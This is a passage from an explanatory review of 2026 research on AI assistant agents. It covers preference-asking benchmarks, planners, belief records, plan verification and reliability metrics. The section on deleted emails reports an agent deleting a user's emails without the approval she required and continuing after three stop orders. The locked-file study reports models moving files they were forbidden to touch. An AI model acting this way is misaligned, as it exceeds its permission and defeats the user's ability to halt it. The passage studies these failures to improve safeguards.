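Flexible preferences score highest partly because missing one still earns partial credit. The very low scores for triggered preferences in shopping are based on only about 35 preferences. In travel, each search includes one option that satisfies every preference, so an assistant that picks it for other reasons also satisfies a triggered preference it never discovered. The higher travel scores are therefore weak evidence that assistants told users what they needed to know.

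Ning and colleagues also included ten tasks in which a user's preference shifts over months. For example, Jordan used to choose window seats but has recently chosen the aisle. In another 11 tasks, the request contradicts a habit, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. On average, the agents got fewer details right in each of these groups than in the benchmark as a whole.

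The agents did better on 13 tasks in which Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent was right about more of the details that only Jordan knew. Agents seem more likely to ask when an option has visibly sold out than when the request leaves something out. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the flight example. An assistant might well consult the user when flight B is full, yet book the 6:00 flight without asking because nothing prevents the booking.

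### The deleted emails

An assistant can stop following even a clearly stated limit partway through a task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows that she ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

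Yue attributed the failure to context compaction. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the history, and the summary left out the instruction.

Her instruction was one sentence in a record that then filled up with search results and emails. A summary such as "the user wants old emails cleared out" could describe the job reasonably well but leave out the need for approval. The model's prompt would then contain neither that requirement nor any sign that it was missing. In a long task, each further summary could omit an instruction in the same way.

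Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had used the test inbox for weeks. That use could not have revealed the problem if the test record never grew long enough to need a summary. If the harness had required Yue to click before each deletion, the emails would have stayed where they were, whatever the summary left out.

The screenshot shows commands and messages but not the summary, so Yue's account is the only evidence that the instruction was lost. Even if compaction did remove it, that doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The harness may have held back her messages until the model finished its turn, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

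The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails, and relies on a single press report. A comment in one of the agent's commands describes moving everything from before 15 February to the trash, except those on a list of emails to keep. That would be less than the entire inbox, and many email services let users restore messages from the trash.

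Assistants can also lose track of a preference even when no harness has summarised anything. In conversations of at most ten questions, Tsaknakis and colleagues found that assistants most often erred by uncovering a preference and later neglecting or contradicting it, or by taking it only partly into account in their answers.

### Missing information and unused information

Some of these experiments changed one thing at a time, which helps separate the causes of failure. When Ning and colleagues added the questioning phase, Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 85 per cent of the details that only Jordan knew and got 82 per cent of all such details right. It evidently used nearly all the answers, so most of its earlier failures on these details came from not asking.

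Sonnet got 74 per cent of the details in the log right both with and without the phase, although the whole log was in its prompt each time. In the other 26 per cent of cases, it either overlooked the information or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Sonnet could have avoided these errors by asking Jordan, but a better reader of the log wouldn't need to ask.

Saracay and colleagues isolated a different cause, the information the assistant gives the user. GPT-5.2's five recommendations included the target garment 65 per cent of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56 per cent of the time. Most of this kind of gap closed when shoppers had complete descriptions of the five items and fully knew their own preferences. In another test, the researchers gave shoppers complete item descriptions during the conversation instead of GPT-4.1-mini's own. The success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent because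 shoppers learned about features that the model's descriptions had left out.

### Training an assistant to ask

Developers can also reward a model for asking good questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, this way on programming and web research tasks. They rewrote precise requests as vague ones and gave the precise version to a simulated user whom the model could question. Each simulated user also had a preference about the conversation, such as being asked no questions.

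The reward for each attempt is the sum of three terms, R = R_prod + R_proact + R_pers:

- R_prod measures success at the task.
- R_proact adds 0.05 if the user can answer every question easily from the precise request. It subtracts 0.1 for each question she can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require work, such as reading the code.
- R_pers adds 0.05 if the model follows her preference about the conversation, and subtracts a penalty for each violation.

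Suppose an attempt earns 0.8 for the task, asks two easy questions and follows the user's preference. Its total is 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9. If the user would have to read the code to answer one of the questions, the total drops to 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The programming task was to find the functions that needed changing. The table gives the scores for vague requests:

| Model | Finding the right functions | Low effort for the user | Following her preference |
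|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS before training | 39 | 44 | 69 |
| Trained on task success only | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| Trained on the full reward | 56 | 76 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 37 | 13 |

Training on task success alone made the model better at the task but worse at following user preferences. The full reward gave nearly the same task score and improved the other two scores. Seed-OSS's average score across programming and research rose from 45 to 62, compared with 40 for GPT-5. The trained model asked at least one question about every vague programming request but seldom asked about precise ones, so it had learned something about when to ask. It also followed preferences about the conversation that were absent from its training.

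Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the trained model, the original Seed-OSS and GPT-5 on 100 tasks each. They gave average ratings of 3.75 to the trained model, 3.45 to the original and 3.79 to GPT-5. The trained model solved 71 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 85 per cent, so the trained model's questions probably made up for some of its weaker programming. In 79 per cent of the sessions, participants thought the number of questions was about right.

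The trained model had a large lead over GPT-5 with simulated users, but the two tied with real people. Some participants complained about excessive or generic questions. The trained model also asked participants more questions that took effort to answer than the other two models did, although such questions had been rare in training.

### Simulated users and automated judges

Of these studies, only that one had people carry out tasks with the assistants. The others used simulated users, which can make an assistant look better or worse than it would with real people. A simulated user replies at once, answers exactly what the assistant asked and never gets annoyed. But it often says nothing unprompted, while a real traveller might see a 6:00 departure on the screen and object. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let simulated users comment on drafts of a summary, success rose from 64–80 per cent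 to 80–100 per cent.

The choice of language model to simulate the user also affects the scores. When Sun and colleagues tested their trained model with five simulators, its score for low effort ranged from 75 to 89, while its score on the programming task varied by only about three points. A ten-point difference between two assistants' questioning skills could therefore be smaller than the difference between two simulators. All 130 of Ning and colleagues' tasks concern one fictional person, so it is hard to know how well their results apply to people with less regular habits.

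Language models often do the grading too, with varying reliability. Ning and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as both the simulated user and the judge, although it was also one of the agents they tested. Its verdicts on 100 attempts agreed with those of human reviewers on 96 per cent of individual criteria. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave consistent results. The GPT-4o judge in Tsaknakis and colleagues' study followed its instructions in only 74 per cent of conversations, according to a majority vote of three other language models.

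In the travel half of *ACCORD*, a program compares each booking with the user's preferences by fixed rules, so no judge is needed. The best model satisfied every preference in only 21 per cent of the tasks. This standard is strict, because the average trip has 11 preferences and missing one fails the whole trip.

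## Whether explicit models make an assistant more reliable and easier to correct

The most direct way to test whether an assistant needs an explicit model is to compare the same language model with and without one. Several studies from 2026 come close to this. The explicit version did much better in some of them and no better in others. It usually also had more computation available, which may explain part of its advantage.

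### Adding a planner

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* compares two ways of using the same language model. Working alone, the model reads a problem and writes a plan. In the pipeline, it translates the same text into PDDL files, which a classical planner uses to search for a plan. If the planner or a validator reports errors, the model repairs the files, for up to four rounds, without human review. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

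| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| PlanBench: Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| PlanBench: disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| PlanBench: disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Natural Plan: calendars | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
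| Natural Plan: meetings | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Natural Plan: trips | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The pipeline made GPT-5.4 nearly perfect on PlanBench but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already nearly perfect. A planner can evidently make up for a model's weak planning, but it adds little when the model already plans well. Gemini still failed about 2 per cent of the time with the pipeline. A planner doesn't break the rules in its files, so these failures must have come from faulty files, searches that found no plan, the translation back into ordinary language, or the grading.

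GPT-5.4 used alone averaged 28 per cent on the four PlanBench sets, which is surprisingly low because the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent on the same sets. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or no extended reasoning. If so, more reasoning might have closed much of the gap without a planner.

The grading was also unreliable. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched the reference answer, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the score for one set of problems varied by 12 points. That variation is too small to explain the PlanBench gains, but more than enough to explain the small differences in the scheduling tasks. Another likely cause of GPT-5.4's very low trip scores is that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while related GPT-5 models counted it only for the city of departure.

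On Sokoban corridors of 90 to 100 squares, the pipeline raised GPT-5's success rate from 34 to 40 per cent but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76 to 68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20. A likely cause of the drops, as in SokoBench, is that the language models described the corridor wrongly to the planner.

### Keeping a separate belief about the world

A plan also depends on facts that the assistant can't observe directly. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program maintains the belief state, which assigns probabilities to what those facts might be. The language model chooses each action based on the current probabilities, without seeing the history.

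They tested the engine on a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. A second sound from the same side raises the probability to about 0.97 and the value to about 6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one sound.

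GPT-4o played 40 games in each of three setups. In one, it received only the latest sound, and in another, it kept track of its belief in its own words. In each of these setups, it opened a door on its first turn in every game and chose correctly 32 times. In the third, it received the engine's probabilities, listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, and chose correctly 38 times.

Part of that advantage may be luck. In a separate run of 25 games with the same prompt and settings, the engine version succeeded 84 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent of the other versions. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to test a version that could read the whole history, but couldn't afford the calls. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the engine is better than an ordinary text record.

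A larger test simulated an attack on a computer network with 64 possible states. The version with a belief expressed in words had the highest average score, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's abstract reports improvements in both environments, but the results support this only for the tiger puzzle.

One control showed that GPT-4o did act on the probabilities it received. When the researchers stopped the engine from updating its probabilities from the sounds, they stayed at 50 per cent for each door, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

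### A written record that checks itself

The Belief-State Engine needs a list of all possible states and the probability of every change between them, which nobody has for an airline's website. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser record that the language model writes in ordinary language within a fixed structure. The record lists the relevant objects, their states and their relationships, with a source and a confidence level for each entry. It also separates what the assistant still has to find out from what it still has to do.

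For the flight, the record might show that B had one free seat at 10:00, according to the airline's page. The "find out" list would include whether cancelling ticket A affects the return leg, and the "do" list would include getting the user a ticket for B. After each action, the assistant proposes an update, and a component called the Belief Sentinel checks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence. The Sentinel uses the same language model as the assistant. If the assistant stops making progress, the system identifies whether it is stalled, repeating itself or working on something irrelevant, and adds an instruction to help it progress again.

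Luo and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on household tasks (ALFWorld), long computer tasks (LOCA-Bench), diagnosing software failures (RCA-100) and diagnosing patients (ClinDiag). The table shows the published scores averaged across the three models.

| Test | Plain history | Full system | Without consistency checks | Without recovery from stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
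| ALFWorld | 79% | 93% | 87% | 85% |
| LOCA-Bench | 59% | 67% | 58% | 61% |
| RCA-100 | 31% | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| ClinDiag | 45% | 51% | 50% | 47% |

The full system beat the plain history and four other ways of managing it, with every model on every test. This is the broadest evidence that a separate record of the state helps current models. It is also evidence that the record alone isn't always enough, because the whole average gain on LOCA-Bench disappeared without the consistency checks. An assistant that relies on a false entry it wrote may do no better than one that rereads its history.

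The system helped most when there was a lot to read. On LOCA-Bench tasks with about 256,000 tokens of context, it beat the best rival by 11 to 16 points, depending on the model. A booking assistant that has worked through hundreds of emails also has a long context.

The extra accuracy required many more tokens. On RCA-100, Qwen3.7-Plus used about five times as many with the full system as with the plain history, mostly to write and check the record. An assistant without the record might also have done better if it had used five times as many tokens to reason or check its answers. The study therefore shows that the record and its upkeep together improve accuracy, but not how much of the gain comes from keeping the state separate.

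### When an accurate table is not enough

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested what happens when a model gets a perfect record of the state but doesn't reason about it. The assistant had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Messages periodically announced that a file's lock had changed, without saying whether the file was now locked. The history always contained enough information to work this out.

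The researchers saved 400 points at which the assistant had to act, for each of two small models, and let the model continue from each point. Before the command, the model received no help, an accurate table showing where every file was and whether it was locked, or its own reasoning about what had happened so far. The figures show how many of the model's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one.

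| Help before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Accurate table | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Its own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

With the table, the models broke the rule in a smaller share of attempts but made many more attempts, so total violations rose for one model and hardly changed for the other. The models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Reasoning evidently both reconstructs the state and connects it to the rule about what the assistant may do.

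This is a serious objection to the idea that an assistant becomes reliable once somebody writes the state down. It applies mainly to assistants that act without reasoning, because the researchers used the table in place of reasoning. Both models were also very small by current standards. The result might differ for a large model that reads the table and then reasons about it.

The table would have been much more useful to a program. A few lines of code could have checked each command against the table and blocked any that would move a locked file, which would have prevented all 52 violations in the table condition.

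Written notes can also do harm when they go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message announcing a change that locked it. When the model acted without reasoning first, it moved the locked file 31 times with its notes available and 10 times with only the earlier commands and observations. When it reasoned first, it still moved the file 21 times with its notes available.

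### Predicting what people will do

An explicit model can also describe people. Fei and Zhao argue in *Mental World Modeling* (2026) that a world model should include what the people in a scene believe, want and consider acceptable. In one of their examples, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. To predict where she will look for it, a model needs her outdated belief as well as the mug's real location.

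MENTIS uses an existing language model without further training. It describes the physical scene and the mental states of the people in it, then works out what the person of interest can observe. For each action she might take, it describes the physical movement and its social meaning, and predicts how the scene and people's mental states would change. It then scores each action for physical plausibility, consistency with her mental state and social appropriateness, and uses a fixed rule to choose one.

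Assodigitale's *Un nuovo modello per agenti AI integra credenze e intenzioni umane* (2026), an Italian news report on the study, gives results for 448 scenes in text, pictures and video. Each scene has six possible responses. The F1 score combines the share of chosen responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the model chose.

| Method, averaged over eight language models | F1 |
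|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Self-consistency | 77.9 |
| Full MENTIS procedure | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Self-consistency means asking the model several times and combining its answers, usually by taking the most common one. It uses no explicit model of anyone's mind, yet it produces more than half of MENTIS's 25-point improvement over direct answers. The fairer estimate of what MENTIS adds is therefore the remaining 10 points.

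The mental states seem to be responsible for that gain. Without them, the average score fell by 12.1 points, to slightly below self-consistency. Fei and Zhao report that the score fell for all eight models, and that the full procedure helped most in scenes about relations between people. According to Assodigitale, GPT-4.1 had the lowest score with the procedure, 84.9, which was still higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6 with self-consistency.

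The study also tested correction in a limited way. When the researchers replaced the system's predictions of how a scene would change with human-written ones, the score rose by 3.5 points, so correcting this part of the explicit model can improve the final choice. The test doesn't show that users could make such corrections in practice, because the replacements came from the answer key.

An assistant's task also differs from that of MENTIS, which predicts what a character in a story will do and writes a new description of the character's mind for every scene. A booking assistant has to find out what its user wants, and can ask her. Even an accurate prediction that she would click on the 6:00 flight because it was cheap wouldn't show that she had overlooked the departure time.

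### A valid plan in a wrong model

As the return flight example showed, a proof that a plan is valid covers only what is in the model. Suppose flight B costs $180, the airline charges $90 to cancel ticket A, and the user lets the assistant spend up to $200 without asking. The action model adds the fare to her spending when the assistant books a flight, but it omits cancellation fees.

| Point in the plan | Spending in the model | Real spending |
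|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 |
| After booking B | $180 | $180 |
| After cancelling A | $180: plan accepted | $270: over her limit |

The checker correctly verifies that the preconditions of both actions hold, that she always has a ticket and ends up with the right one, and that her modelled spending never exceeds $200. The proof is valid, but the assistant still spends $70 more than she allowed.

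Correcting the model takes one extra effect in the cancel action and the amount of the fee in the problem file:

```
(:action cancel
  :parameters (?f)
  :precondition (holds ?f)
  :effect (and (not (holds ?f))
               (increase (spent) (cancel-fee ?f))))
```

The checker now rejects the plan before the assistant has booked anything, so the assistant has to ask. The same line protects her on every later trip, as long as the assistant looks up the right fee each time.

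Checks inside the model could not have revealed the missing fee. The same is true of beliefs about the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that none of their guarantees hold if the model behind the probabilities is wrong. The PDDL pipeline has a similar limit. When it could use only its fixed repair routines, it most often called the one for syntax errors, which would not catch the missing fee because a file can omit the fee and still have correct syntax.

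The assistant has to look outside the formal model to find the omission. It could ask the airline for a quote before cancelling and compare that with the predicted cost. It could also check the card statement afterwards, where an unexpected $90 charge would point to the cancel action, but by then the user has paid. A language model was probably trained on many complaints about cancellation fees, so it might detect that the formal model omits one. This is a good reason to use it to review the formal model as well as write it.

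### Whether people correct what they can see

A user might also catch the fee herself if the assistant shows her its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. A language model first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulation. The study examined how people's involvement in either stage affected the results and their trust in them.

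Involving people helped repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, which supports the claim that a visible plan is easier to correct. But involvement didn't make people better at judging when to trust the outcome. He et al. think plausible plans may have misled them.

The flight plan, "Book flight B for $180, then cancel ticket A", would look plausible too, because it is clear, in the right order and within the user's limit. If she approves it, she may trust the result more than if she had never seen the plan, even though the plan left out the fee.

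Taking part also required considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse. He and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the user's involvement to the task and the person. For the flight, asking her one question about the total cost would probably protect her better than asking her to approve every step.

The study appeared in April 2025, so its participants used much weaker language models than those of late 2026. Better models will write fewer bad plans, but the remaining bad ones may be harder to spot. If a serious error appears in only one trip in a hundred, users may stop reading the plans carefully long before they encounter one.

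To correct an error, an assistant must notice it and then change what it does. Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences in a model's reasoning that stated whether a file was locked. The model's answers about the lock shifted, but its next command changed in only one pair of cases. When they replaced the whole reasoning with reasoning from a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. The model seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion more than the facts stated in it.

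A user who changes "no departures before 8:00" to "no departures before 7:00" should therefore not assume that an assistant will revise a plan it has already written. The harness should discard the old plan and have the assistant make a new one. A classical planner avoids this problem because it computes each plan from the facts currently in its files.

### Why average success is a poor measure of trust

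All the comparisons so far use averages, but a user wants to know whether she can hand over the same kind of task again and again. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting a strict measure called pass^k, which is the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks in a test. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That is useful if somebody can pick out the successful attempt, but a traveller can't pick the best of eight bookings after the assistant has paid for all of them.

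If a task has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 3 is 84/120, or 70 per cent. The tester repeats this for every task and takes the average.

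Two assistants that both succeed 90 per cent of the time can have very different pass^8 scores. If one has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 43 per cent. If the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90 per cent. The second assistant is easier to use safely, because its developer can find the tasks it fails and have a person do those.

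Published averages therefore leave a wide range of possible values. The table shows that range for four recent scores, assuming independent attempts.

| System and test | Average success | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, tasks on the simulated iPhone | 48% | 0.3% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3 with the belief record, LOCA-Bench | 71% | 6% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 with the PDDL pipeline, Depots | 90% | 43% | 90% |
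| GLM-5.3 with the belief record, ALFWorld | 97% | 78% | 97% |

The results of Malek and colleagues allow a closer estimate for one 2026 model, Kimi-K2.5. In their grid world, it found a working route on its first attempt 75 per cent of the time and within three attempts 95 per cent of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 98 per cent, so some tasks must have been harder than others. Together, the two figures put its pass^3, the rate at which it would find a route on all three attempts, at about 50 per cent.

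Explicit models affect how consistently an assistant succeeds, as well as how often, because a rule in code gives the same result every time. Suppose a fifth of trips have tickets with a cancellation fee. An assistant that omits the fee from its model but makes no other mistakes always fails on those trips and succeeds on the rest, so its average and its pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at the same trip succeed) are both 80 per cent. An assistant without an explicit model that has a 95 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a better average, but its pass^8 is 66 per cent.

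The first assistant's failures are also easier to reproduce, since anyone who repeats the booking will get the same unexpected charge. It overcharges every traveller whose ticket carries a fee until somebody adds the missing line, which raises both of its scores to 100 per cent.
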